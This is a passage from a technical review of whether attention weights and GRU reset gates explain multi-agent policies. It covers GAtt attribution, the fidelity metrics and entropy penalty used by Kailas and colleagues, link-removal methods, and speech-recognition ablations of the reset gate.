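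Averaging over heads can hide the restriction. Suppose the first head ranks B above C and the second ranks C above B. One receiver might have weights of 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C in the first head, and 0.39 and 0.61 in the second, for an average of about 0.65 on B. Another receiver could have weights of 0.61 and 0.39 in the first head, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second, for an average of about 0.65 on C. A plot of the averages would look as if the receivers had ranked their neighbours individually, although each head ranks them in the same order for every receiver.

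The dot-product attention in HGRN and DGN can also rank senders differently for each receiver, so static attention can't explain why communication did harm in Pursuit. Dot products have a lesser limit, which Brody and colleagues illustrate with three senders whose vectors lie at equal intervals along a line. The score changes at a constant rate along the line, so the middle sender can never have the highest weight. If foragers' vectors differed only in how much food each could see, attention would favour the forager that saw the most or the one that saw the least, never one that saw a moderate amount. Brody and colleagues don't expect this to be harmful in practice, since each node has only a few neighbours.

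### Combining the weights of several layers

A network with two attention layers has two sets of weights, and people who want one number per link often average them. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that averaging ignores how information travels through the layers. Their alternative, GAtt, traces back from one node's output along every route by which information reached it. These routes form a computation tree, in which the same link can appear more than once.

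Their example is a link from node 40 to node 27 in a two-layer network. The link carries information directly in the second layer, where its weight is 0.25. It also carries information in the first layer, with a weight of 0.9, but that information then has to pass through node 27's weight on itself, which is also 0.25. The link's total is

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

Let $\alpha_{ji}$ be the weight that node $j$ gives node $i$ in the first layer, and $\beta_{vj}$ the weight that node $v$ gives node $j$ in the second. For the output of node $v$, the link from $i$ to $j$ has score $\beta_{vj}\alpha_{ji}$, plus $\beta_{vi}$ if $j = v$.

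Averaging can reverse the order of two links. The link from node 40 to node 27 has an average weight of 0.575. If a link from a more distant node, 70, to node 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its average is 0.9, so it appears more important. But node 27 receives the first-layer information from node 70 only through its weight of 0.25 on node 40, which gives 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The second-layer weight of 0.9 affects node 40's output but not node 27's.

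Shin and colleagues tested both scores, GAtt and the average, on trained networks that classify scientific papers or web pages from their citations or links. They weakened one link at a time and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On the citation dataset Cora, in a two-layer network with the original attention formula, this fall had a correlation of 0.85 with the GAtt score and 0.18 with the average. Across seven datasets and two network depths, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.88 for GAtt and 0.05 to 0.37 for the average.

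They also used an artificial network of infected and healthy nodes, where each healthy node's label is its distance from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path to that infected node. A three-layer GATv2 reached 99.9% test accuracy, yet its averaged weights scored only 0.47 at identifying the links on the path, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GAtt scored 0.86 with the same weights. An uninformative attention plot can therefore result from how the weights were combined, even if the weights contain the correct explanation.

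The gain is large, but part of it comes from separating near links from distant ones. A simplified version of GAtt, which sums a link's weights wherever it appears in the tree without scaling them down along the route, still reached 0.77 on Cora with two layers, though only 0.64 with three. Direct links appear more often in the tree and generally have larger effects, so a score can correlate well with the effects without ranking the direct neighbours correctly. Agent 0's two neighbours were presumably both direct, so the relevant test would compare only direct links.

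GAtt also did much worse with GATv2 on the confidence measure. Its correlation on Cora was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the average. GAtt still predicted well which links would change the predicted class, scoring 0.96 on the scale from chance to perfect. Shin and colleagues leave the effect of different attention formulas to future work.

One possible reason is that they weakened a link by setting its score to zero before the softmax, which still gives the link some weight. With scores of 0, 2 and 1, as in the first example of attention between agents, setting B's score to zero lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.21, but A's weight doesn't change because its score is already zero. The procedure would strengthen a link with a negative score. The size of the intervention therefore depends on the general level of the scores, which may differ between the two formulas.

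Applying GAtt to HGRN would require further decisions. Skip connections probably carry the first layer's sum to the GRU, and no attention weight measures how much the GRU uses that route compared with the second layer. GAtt also scores links rather than the agents whose observations pass along them. In the earlier two-layer calculation, agent 1's observation made up 0.14 of agent 0's second sum. GAtt would score the link from agent 1 to agent 0 at 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66, because that link also carries what agent 1 received from others. Both numbers are correct, but only the 0.14 concerns agent 0's reliance on what agent 1 saw.

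Two 2026 studies of language models found little connection between attention and behaviour, though both used averaged weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* examines models told not to use a particular word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* tests five inserted texts. Only one affected behaviour, and it was not the one that received the most attention. That comparison used 36 matched cases and only one attention layer. Language models have many layers and heads, so averaging could easily hide differences in how they route information, as it hid the infection path in Shin and colleagues' network.

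## Removing the links that attention marks as important

In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Siva Kailas, Shalin Jain and Harish Ravichandar ran the same kind of test on teams of agents. They weakened the links between agents according to the trained policies' attention weights and measured how much the policies' outputs changed. They also tested two explanation methods that don't read attention weights, which allows a comparison with attention.

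### Agents that cannot see each other

The policies control simulated robots in three tasks, with a separate policy for each team size (three, four or five). Agents cannot sense their teammates, so they learn about them only from messages.

In blind navigation, each agent has to reach its own goal without hitting the others, and observes only its own position, velocity and goal. In blind passage, agents start in a cross-shaped formation on one side of a wall, file through a narrow gap and re-form on the other side. In blind discovery, the team looks for a landmark and succeeds when two agents are on it at once. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, and whether the landmark is close by.

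The policies are much simpler than HGRN. An encoder processes each observation, a single GATv2 attention layer takes a weighted sum of the results, and a decoder turns that sum into an action. Because there is no GRU or second attention layer, the weight on a teammate applies only to that teammate's current observation and affects only the receiving agent's action. This removes several of the ambiguities in the reading of agent 0. Every agent receives messages from the whole team, including itself, at every step.

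Kailas and colleagues ran 50 episodes in each of the nine settings and averaged the scores over all time steps. These episodes show how much the scores vary with the starting positions, but not how much they would vary if the policy were retrained.

### Three ways to mark the important links

Each explanation is a mask that gives every link a number from 0 (not part of the explanation) to 1 (fully part of it).

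The simplest method, Attention Explainer from the graph-network library PyTorch Geometric, uses the attention weights themselves as the mask. According to the library's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*, it applies no threshold and by default takes the highest weight across heads and layers.

GNNExplainer searches for a mask by trial. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small part of the graph that leaves the network as certain as possible of its original prediction. Large graphs have far too many parts to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives each link an adjustable number $M$, turns it into a mask value $\sigma(M)$ between 0 and 1, and improves these numbers by gradient descent. For a classifier that predicted class $y$, it minimises

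$$-\log P\big(y \mid A\odot\sigma(M)\big)$$

where $A$ contains the links of the graph. Extra terms keep the mask small and push its values towards 0 or 1. The search starts afresh for every prediction.

GraphMask either keeps or drops each link entirely. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) trains a small second network to decide this from the information that the original network has when it computes the message. The second network learns from many examples to drop as many links as it can while keeping the original network's output within a set tolerance. GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a learned constant vector, because a graph network can become unstable if a node has far fewer neighbours than in training.

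Ying and colleagues had already compared GNNExplainer with attention on artificial graphs for which they knew the correct explanation. GNNExplainer was more accurate than the alternatives by 17.1% on average. They object to attention partly because a link has the same weight whichever node's prediction is being explained. This objection doesn't apply to the robots' policies, where each link leads to one agent and affects only that agent's action.

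### Necessary links and sufficient links

Kailas and colleagues score a mask with four numbers. $F(G)$ is the policy's output with all links in place, $F(S)$ is its output with only the links in the explanation, and $F(G\setminus S)$ is its output with only the remaining links.

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G)-F(G\setminus S)| \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G)-F(S)|$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_- \qquad \mathrm{GEF} = 1-\exp\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F(G)\,\|\,F(S))\big)$$

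Positive fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, is the change in output after removing the explanation, and should be large if the marked links were necessary. Negative fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, is the change after removing everything else, and should be small if the marked links were sufficient. Delta fidelity combines the two, and higher values are better. Unfaithfulness, or GEF, also compares the full output with the output under the explanation, but treats both as probability distributions over actions. GEF ranges from 0 for identical distributions towards 1 for very different ones.

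If the mask values lie between 0 and 1, "removing" a link means weakening it. A link with an attention weight of 0.6 has a mask value of 0.6 in the explanation and 0.4 in what remains after the explanation is removed. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a different procedure, which first applies a threshold or a ranking to such scores to decide which links to select.

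The formulas do not specify how a mask value of 0.6 acts on the network. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* shows that the library multiplies each message by its mask value after attention has weighted it, so changing one mask value does not change the other messages. This is a graded form of what Di Mauro and colleagues call silencing. Kailas and colleagues used the library but do not describe this step, so the calculations below assume that they kept its standard method.

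The forager with neighbours B, C and D can serve as an example. Its attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weighted messages add 0.06, 0.30 and −0.20 to the gap between the Q-values for north and east, for a total of 0.16. If the attention weights are the mask, the gap under the explanation is

$$0.6\times0.06+0.3\times0.30+0.1\times(-0.20)=0.106$$

The rest has mask values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which give 0.054. The table compares this mask with others. For the last column, the forager again samples its action with a temperature of 0.2.

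| Explanation | Gap under explanation | Gap under the rest | Positive fidelity | Negative fidelity | Delta fidelity | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| C only | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| D only | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| Attention weights | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

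Delta fidelity correctly favours C over B and D, because C is the only neighbour whose absence would send the forager east. Unfaithfulness slightly favours B over C. The attention mask ranks B first, yet it has a positive delta fidelity and very low unfaithfulness. A mask can therefore score well as a whole even if its top-ranked neighbour isn't the one that matters most.

Marking all three neighbours matches C's delta fidelity and gets a perfect score for unfaithfulness, although it explains nothing. Comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size, so *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares methods at matched sizes. The three methods that Kailas and colleagues tested are not matched in this way, because an agent's attention weights always add up to 1, whereas the masks from the other two methods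 can have any total from zero to the number of links.

### Attention weights of ordinary policies

On policies trained in the usual way, GNNExplainer tended to have the highest delta fidelity, followed by raw attention and then GraphMask. GraphMask also had the worst unfaithfulness. On that measure, attention was marginally better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine settings and marginally worse in the other four.

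Kailas and colleagues suggest that GraphMask did badly because an agent often uses a little information from every other agent, which a hard mask can't represent. The scoring may also have disadvantaged GraphMask, which learns to replace messages with a constant vector. If the test removed the messages instead, it scored the masks under conditions they weren't trained for.

Attention's second place is better than it looks in one respect, because GNNExplainer repeatedly adjusts its masks to preserve the trained network's output, which is very nearly what negative fidelity and unfaithfulness measure. The attention weights are not adjusted to do well on these tests, yet they did about as well as GNNExplainer on unfaithfulness.

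A higher score also doesn't prove that GNNExplainer describes the policy's workings more accurately. Schlichtkrull and colleagues show this with a network that decides whether a graph has more links of one colour than of another. The network has to count all the links of both colours, so the correct explanation includes all of them. But if the answer is "more black than blue", a single black link is enough to produce the same answer, and GNNExplainer tends to keep only that link. It found 17% of the relevant links and had an F1 score of 28.7 out of 100, against 99.4 for GraphMask. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Here, GNNExplainer's mask would have excellent negative fidelity although it leaves out most of what the network used.

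The comparison lacks a simple control that shuffles the same attention weights among the links. Serrano and Smith's random sentences served this purpose in the text experiments. A shuffled mask has the same total and spread as the real one, so any difference in score would come from which teammate has which weight. Without this control, second place out of three could mean that the weights identify the influential teammates fairly well, or only that a soft mask of about this size does reasonably well on these tests.

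An exact test is also possible for teams this small. With a single attention layer, an agent's action depends on at most five incoming links, which have only 32 possible subsets. A researcher could run the policy on all 32 at a given step and see which links change the action, alone or together. GNNExplainer and GraphMask use approximations because this is impossible in graphs with thousands of links.

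### Training the policy to concentrate its attention

After seeing these results, Kailas and colleagues changed the training. They added the entropy of the attention weights to the loss that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,H(\alpha)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the ordinary loss of their training method, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They set $\lambda$ to 10 for navigation and 50 for the other two tasks. Since low entropy means concentrated attention, the penalty pushes each agent to attend to few teammates, or to itself.

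With the penalty, attention became the best of the three explanations on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness, in all tasks and team sizes. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask's explanations became more sufficient but less necessary, so its delta fidelity stayed about the same, though its unfaithfulness improved.

Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss of performance, but their figures vary more than this suggests. In the table, success is the share of agents that reached their goals in navigation and passage, and the share of episodes in which the team found the landmark in discovery. Steps are the number of steps the team needed to finish.

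| Task and team size | Reward, ordinary | Reward, penalty | Success, ordinary | Success, penalty | Steps, ordinary | Steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 48 | 49 |
| Navigation, 4 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61 | 64 |
| Navigation, 5 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 201 | 176 |
| Passage, 3 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45 | 49 |
| Passage, 4 | 44.5 | 32.1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 120 | 120 |
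| Passage, 5 | 37.9 | 33.2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 85 | 100 |
| Discovery, 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 112 | 145 |
| Discovery, 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 95 | 135 |
| Discovery, 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 113 | 109 |

Navigation hardly changed, apart from a possible improvement with five agents. In the passage task with four agents, reward fell by 28%, but success rose from 0.69 to 1.0. The share of episodes without a collision between agents fell from 0.58 to 0.32, which probably explains part of the lower reward. The standard deviations of the reward are large, at 17.3 and 27.1, but over 50 episodes the gap in reward is about 2.7 times its standard error. The two policies evidently cross the passage in different ways, and which is better depends on how much a collision matters.

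The penalty may help when the team grows. When Kailas and colleagues ran navigation policies trained with five agents on teams of eight, success was 0.20 for the ordinary policy and 0.45 for the one with the penalty. However, attention's advantage over GNNExplainer as an explanation shrank in the larger teams.

Training with the penalty produces a different policy, and that policy's high scores don't carry over to policies trained without the penalty, such as HGRN, whose weights someone may already have interpreted. The penalty is a way to build policies with more readable attention, with a trade-off that varies by task. As with the penalty that Jiang and colleagues used to keep attention steady, the pattern in the weights is partly a result of the designers' choices.

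### Whether lower entropy separates the explanation from the rest

Kailas and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. They measure the distance $D$ between the explanation and the rest by adding up the differences between their mask values. For one agent with attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the explanation has mask value $a_j$ on link $j$ and the rest has $1-a_j$, so the distance is

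$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{N}|a_j-(1-a_j)|=\sum_{j=1}^{N}|2a_j-1|$$

$D$ is smallest when the weights are equal, where entropy is highest. It is largest when one weight is 1 and the others are 0, where entropy is zero. Both $D$ and negative entropy are convex. Kailas and colleagues conclude from these facts that minimising entropy widens the separation.

The facts are correct, but two convex functions with the same minimum need not rise together on the way up. If no weight is above one half, every term in the sum is $1-2a_j$, and since the weights add up to 1, the total is always $N-2$. Only one weight can exceed one half, and if it does, its term becomes $2a_j-1$ instead. The distance therefore has a simple form:

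$$D = N-2+4\max\big(0,\ a_{\max}-\tfrac12\big)$$

It depends only on the largest weight and doesn't change until that weight exceeds one half. The table gives examples for an agent with four neighbours, including itself. The last column is explained below.

| Attention weights | Entropy | Distance $D$ | Delta fidelity in a simple case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.0 | −0.50 |
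| 0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 | 1.11 | 2.4 | −0.17 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.43 | 3.6 | 0.63 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Going from equal weights to two weights of 0.5 halves the entropy and leaves $D$ at 2.0. Going from the second row to the third lowers both the entropy and $D$. So $D$ doesn't vary monotonically with entropy, and a penalty on entropy can reduce the separation it is supposed to increase. Kailas and colleagues notice that $D$ is flat near equal weights and give this as a reason to penalise entropy instead of $D$, but the flat region extends far beyond that neighbourhood.

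Their conclusion does hold if the penalty is strong enough. The largest weight is always at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy, so when $H$ is below 0.69, the largest weight is above one half and $D$ is above its minimum. The trained policies may well have had entropy this low, given how strong the penalties were.

A second gap is that $D$ compares two masks, whereas fidelity compares the policy's outputs. Kailas and colleagues present the inference from $D$ to fidelity as a hypothesis and support it with experiments.

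There is a more direct explanation if the mask multiplies messages that attention has already weighted. Suppose all the neighbours send the same message, and the output is proportional to the weighted sum and equals 1 with all links in place. The explanation then produces $\sum_j a_j^2$, because each weight counts twice, and the rest produces what is left. The delta fidelity is

$$\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = 2\sum_j a_j^2 - 1$$

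as in the last column of the table. With equal weights, the attention mask shrinks every message to a quarter and the rest keeps three quarters, so the rest reproduces the original output better than the explanation does. With all the weight on one neighbour, the explanation reproduces it exactly. In these examples delta fidelity rises whenever entropy falls, even where $D$ does not. (The library leaves an agent's link to itself at full strength if the attention layer added that link, which would soften these figures.)

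In this example the score for attention rises from −0.5 to 1, even though the neighbours are interchangeable and the weights can't show which one matters more. Some of the improvement that Kailas and colleagues found could have arisen this way. Such an improvement is real, because an agent that gives one teammate all its attention takes nothing from the others at that step. But attention's low score on ordinary policies may also be due to how widely the weights are spread, since spread-out weights make a weak mask even if they rank the neighbours correctly.

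### Inputs that the policy never met in training

Fidelity scores also assume that the policy responds sensibly when links are missing. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that this assumption often fails. In one standard dataset, a network predicts whether molecules cause mutations, and the correct explanation is a chemical group with only two links. Negative fidelity requires the network to classify those two links alone, although it was trained only on whole molecules. If the network misclassifies them, the correct explanation gets a bad score. Zheng and colleagues prove that positive, negative and delta fidelity can all rank explanations wrongly for this reason, and propose more robust versions.

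The robots' policies seem especially prone to this problem. During training, every agent received information from the whole team at every step, and its attention weights always added up to 1. If an agent in a team of four has equal weights, masking with those weights shrinks the summed vector to a quarter of its usual length, and the decoder has probably never received such an input. Deleting links is less likely to cause this problem for the foragers in Surviving, whose neighbours come and go.

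This again complicates the comparison between ordinary policies and those with the penalty. When one weight is close to 1, the attention mask leaves the sum at nearly its normal length, so the decoder gets a familiar input in the sufficiency test. Attention could score better after the penalty partly for this reason.

The experiments with larger teams give a rough idea of how well the policies cope when the graph changes and the softmax redistributes the weights. An ordinary navigation policy trained with three agents had success rates of 1.0, 0.82 and 0.90 in teams of four, five and six. For one trained with five agents, the success rate dropped from 0.80 to 0.52 with one extra teammate. These experiments added links instead of removing them, and larger teams are also harder to steer without collisions. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the policies handle every altered graph well.

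Letting links fail during training, as with the data-collecting drones, would make missing messages familiar but produce a different policy. To test an existing policy, a researcher can keep the links and replace the messages. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* does this for graph classifiers. It gives the masked nodes features from elsewhere in the same graph and averages the predictions over ten random rearrangements. With robots, a researcher could similarly send agent A an observation that B made at another moment. The sum would keep a normal length, and the test would show whether A's action depends on what B sees now.

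### The method of removal decides what counts as important

Different ways of removing a link can give different results, even when the policy copes well with the altered input. Suppose agent A gives B a weight of 0.98, and C and itself 0.01 each, and that B and C both report the same obstacle. Silencing B leaves the other two weights at 0.01, so A loses almost everything it receives and B looks indispensable. If B is deleted instead, the softmax raises the weights on C and A to 0.5 each, and A still learns about the obstacle from C, so B looks much less important. Silencing shows how much A's current calculation takes from B, while deletion shows how A would manage if B were out of range.

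Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in a network that labels the roles of words in a sentence. The network multiplies each message by a learned gate value between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for a measure of importance. When they dropped the messages with unusually low gate values, 42% of the total, the F1 score fell by 16.1%. With GraphMask, they could mask at least 84% of the messages with a loss of less than 1%. GraphMask chose better messages to drop, but some of the difference may be because it also replaced them with a learned vector.

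The question also arises for teams of language models, where researchers remove whole agents instead of links. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each agent contributed to a team's success at planning tasks in a Minecraft-like world. When they removed agents from teams with a central coordinator, a few agents had most of the importance (0.58 on a scale where 1 means equal shares), because the team could hardly function without the coordinator. When they instead replaced an agent's underlying model but kept its role, the importance was spread almost evenly (0.93).

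One shortcut is to ask a language model to predict what would happen without an agent, instead of removing the agent. The predictions disagreed with the results of real removal in 30 to 52% of cases, and most of these errors were predictions that the team would succeed when it failed.

Lu and colleagues also found that removing one agent at a time can miss overlapping contributions. In a set of office tasks, two agents had the same role, and adding the second brought no gain. Most agents had an importance close to zero when measured by removing them one at a time from the full team, but averaging over smaller teams showed that they did contribute. The same could happen if B and C report the same obstacle and have similar attention weights. Deleting either link alone would change little, so a researcher would have to delete both to find out that A relied on the report.

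## What a reset gate says about memory

Researchers have changed attention weights and cut links in trained networks, but no published study appears to have held the reset gates of a trained multi-agent policy constant and recorded what changes. Anyone judging the claim that agent 0's rising reset gate meant growing reliance on memory therefore has to work from the GRU's equations and from experiments on other networks. The closest experiments involve speech recognition, arithmetic and agents that act alone.

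### Two routes into the new memory

For a single unit of a GRU, write $h$ for its old state, $x$ for the contribution of the current input and $u$ for the recurrent weight, which sets how strongly the old state feeds into the candidate. The new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = z\,h + (1-z)\tanh(x + u\,r\,h)$$

The first term is the copied memory, and the second, which contains the reset gate $r$, is the candidate's share.

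One way to measure how much the new state relies on memory is to set $h$ to zero, keep both gates at the same values and see how far the new state moves:

$$\Delta = z\,h + (1-z)\big[\tanh(x + u\,r\,h) - \tanh(x)\big]$$

The table gives the result for a unit with an old state of 0.8 and an input term of 0.2. The last two columns show how much of memory's effect comes through each of the two routes.

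| Reset gate | Update gate | Recurrent weight | New state | New state with memory erased | Effect of memory | By copying | Through the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.733 | 0.178 | 0.556 | 0.080 | 0.476 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.747 | 0.020 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.258 | 0.178 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.113 | 0.118 | −0.006 | 0.320 | −0.326 |

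The units in the first two rows end in almost the same state, but the one with the lower reset gate relies more on memory because it copies nine tenths of its old state. Ranking the two units' reliance on memory by their reset gates alone would therefore give the wrong order.

In the third row the reset gate is again 0.9, but the recurrent weight is zero, so the old state has no effect through that gate. Erasing the old state changes the new one by only 0.08, all of it through copying. In the last row both gates are well open, but the old state affects the new one through the reset gate and through copying with opposite signs. The two effects almost cancel, so erasing the old state would barely change the new one.

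A GRU can also remember when its gates never change. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, construct a small GRU in which every gate stays at 0.5. One of its units has a recurrent weight of zero but still keeps a record of past inputs, in which each input's contribution halves at every step. A plot of that unit's reset gate would be a flat line, and changing the gate would have no effect because the recurrent weight is zero.

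A forager might use the two routes for different purposes. Suppose a neighbour reports food three squares to the north, and the forager then moves one square north. If its memory stores positions relative to itself, copying the old record would be a mistake. The GRU has to compute "two squares north" from the old record and the latest observation, which it can do only through the candidate, with the reset gate open. A rising reset gate could therefore mean that the network is revising its memory, whereas a high update gate would mean that it is keeping the memory unchanged, and in both cases the agent may rely on what it has stored.

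### Old memory also moves the gates

The calculation above held the gates fixed, but a GRU computes its gates partly from the old state. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) write out the full dependence of the new state on the old one. For a single unit it is

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{new}}}{\partial h} = z + (1-z)\,(1-\tilde h^2)\,u\,\big(r + h\,r'\,u_r\big) + (h-\tilde h)\,z'\,u_z$$

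Here $\tilde h$ is the candidate, $u_r$ and $u_z$ are the weights from the old state to the two gates, and $r' = r(1-r)$ and $z' = z(1-z)$ measure how sensitive each gate is to its input. The terms with $u_r$ and $u_z$ are the indirect effects, in which the old state changes a gate and the gate changes the new state. If both weights are zero, a small change in the old state changes the new state by 0.48 times as much in the first row of the table and 0.91 times in the second.

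A test that erases memory therefore has to specify whether the gates are held fixed or recomputed. Suppose that in each of the first two rows the update gate would be 0.5 if the memory were empty. Running the step again with an empty memory then gives a new state of 0.099 in both rows, and the effect of memory becomes 0.635 in the first and 0.649 in the second. The two units now appear to rely on memory almost equally, whereas the second seemed to rely on it much more when the gates were fixed. The choice resembles the one between silencing a message and deleting a link. Fixing the gates isolates the effect of the memory's content, while recomputing them also includes the memory's influence on how the GRU handles the input.

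How long memory lasts is a further question, and there the update gate has the more direct role. Can and colleagues analyse large GRUs with random weights. Near the resting state, where all units are at zero, each pattern of disturbance shrinks or grows by a factor $\lambda$ per step, and these factors fill a disc in the complex plane:

$$|\lambda - z| \le (1-z)\,r\,a$$

The number $a$ sets the size of the recurrent weights. With $a = 1$, a reset gate of 0.1 and an update gate of 0.9, every factor lies between about 0.89 and 0.91 in size, so any disturbance takes roughly seven steps to halve. If the two gate values are swapped, the largest factor is still 0.91, but the disc is wide and centred on 0.1. A typical factor is then about 0.58, and a typical disturbance halves in little more than one step.

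So in this setting, the network with the lower reset gate has the longer memory for most of what it stores. More generally, Can and colleagues find that the update gate creates slowly changing patterns, while the reset gate affects the network's stability and the complexity of its behaviour. The formula may not describe a trained HGRN agent, because training changes the weights, but the formula gives no reason to treat the reset gate as the main measure of memory.

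### Retrieving and retaining

Published descriptions of the reset gate often confuse the two routes. Ye and colleagues describe it as weighting historical features in the GRU's output, although it weights them only in the candidate. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026), in which an agent adjusts wall temperatures to influence the flow of a heated fluid, similarly describes the reset gate as controlling how much past memory the network retains at each step. In the second row of the table, though, the unit retains 90% of its old state even though the reset gate is 0.1.

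*Discrete Event, Continuous Time RNNs* (2017) describes the gates more accurately, with the update gate controlling what to store and the reset gate what to retrieve. On this account, a high reset gate means that the GRU uses its old memory to compute a candidate for the new one. The update gate then determines whether that candidate replaces the old memory.

Low values are just as easy to misread. When the reset gate is near 0, the candidate is computed as if the unit were reading the first symbol of a sequence. Chung and colleagues describe the whole unit this way, but that holds only if the update gate also lets the candidate in. With a reset gate of exactly 0 and an update gate of 0.9, the unit in the table would have a new state of 0.740, of which 0.720 is copied memory.

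In the version of the GRU in Chung and colleagues' paper, a unit's candidate can still depend on history when the unit's own reset gate is closed, because old values can reach it through the open reset gates of other units.

### Speech recognisers with and without the gate

In *Light Gated Recurrent Units for Speech Recognition*, Ravanelli, Brakel and colleagues (2018) examined both gates in a trained network and then tried removing one. Their networks identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, from a description of the audio computed every 10 milliseconds.

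They suspected that the reset and update gates largely duplicate each other. In their GRU, which follows Cho and colleagues' convention, lowering either gate can give more importance to the current sound.

Averaged over all units, a GRU's reset and update gates rise and fall together in a plot of part of a recording. To measure this, Ravanelli and colleagues trained a bidirectional GRU with one layer of 200 units and computed the cross-correlation of the two averages. It peaked with no delay, at about 66% of the update gate's peak autocorrelation.

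Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, that 66% depends on how much each gate varies. A reset gate that moved in perfect step with the update gate but only two thirds as far would give about the same figure. The printed formula also omits the usual subtraction of each gate's average level. Without it, an update gate fixed at 0.6 and a reset gate fixed at 0.4 would give 67%, even though neither changes. But Ravanelli and colleagues probably did subtract the averages, because the peak grew over the first three or four passes through the training data. Untrained gates usually start near 0.5, so without the subtraction the figure should have started close to 100%.

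In this network, then, a rising mean reset gate tended to accompany more copying of old memory. Someone who took the rise as a sign of greater reliance on memory might well have been right, but the reset gate's own route, through the candidate, need not have been responsible. For the unit in the table with a recurrent weight of 1, raising both gates from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the effect of memory from 0.148 to 0.773. The part that passes through the candidate shrinks from 0.068 to 0.053 because the rising update gate gives the candidate less weight, so the increase comes from copying.

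Ravanelli and colleagues then trained networks without the reset gate. The candidate becomes

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U h_{t-1}\big)$$

which is the same as fixing every reset gate at 1 before training. The comparison used larger networks, with five layers of 465 units, and at least five training runs per version. The phone error rate was 17.1% with the gate and 17.2% without it. With two other ways of encoding the sound, the rates were 16.7% for both versions, and 15.3% with the gate against 15.2% without. An earlier paper by the group, *Improving speech recognition by revising gated recurrent units* (2017), already reported these error rates and called the reset gate's role in speech recognition negligible.

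Removing the reset gate even lowered the word error rate by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points on simulated recordings of someone speaking across an echoing apartment. On real recordings from the apartment, the reduction was 0.1 to 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. Ravanelli and colleagues suggest that a gate for discarding the past is less useful here because echoes carry earlier sounds into later moments.

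This result is hard to reconcile with reading a high reset gate as strong reliance on memory. On that reading, a network with every reset gate fixed at 1 would always rely on memory as strongly as possible, so it should have trouble whenever the past is irrelevant. But it recognised speech just as well, presumably because it learned to control its use of memory with the update gate and the recurrent weights.

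As with the other ablations, the reset gates may still have served a function in the original network that the retrained one performs by other means. Ravanelli and colleagues offer some evidence from the original network, whose reset-gate parameters had smaller gradients during training than the corresponding update-gate parameters. For the input weights, the average gradient size was 0.22 for the reset gate and 0.85 for the update gate. They conclude that the reset gate had less effect on the training objective, though they also note that its signal passes through two squashing functions, which tends to shrink gradients anyway.

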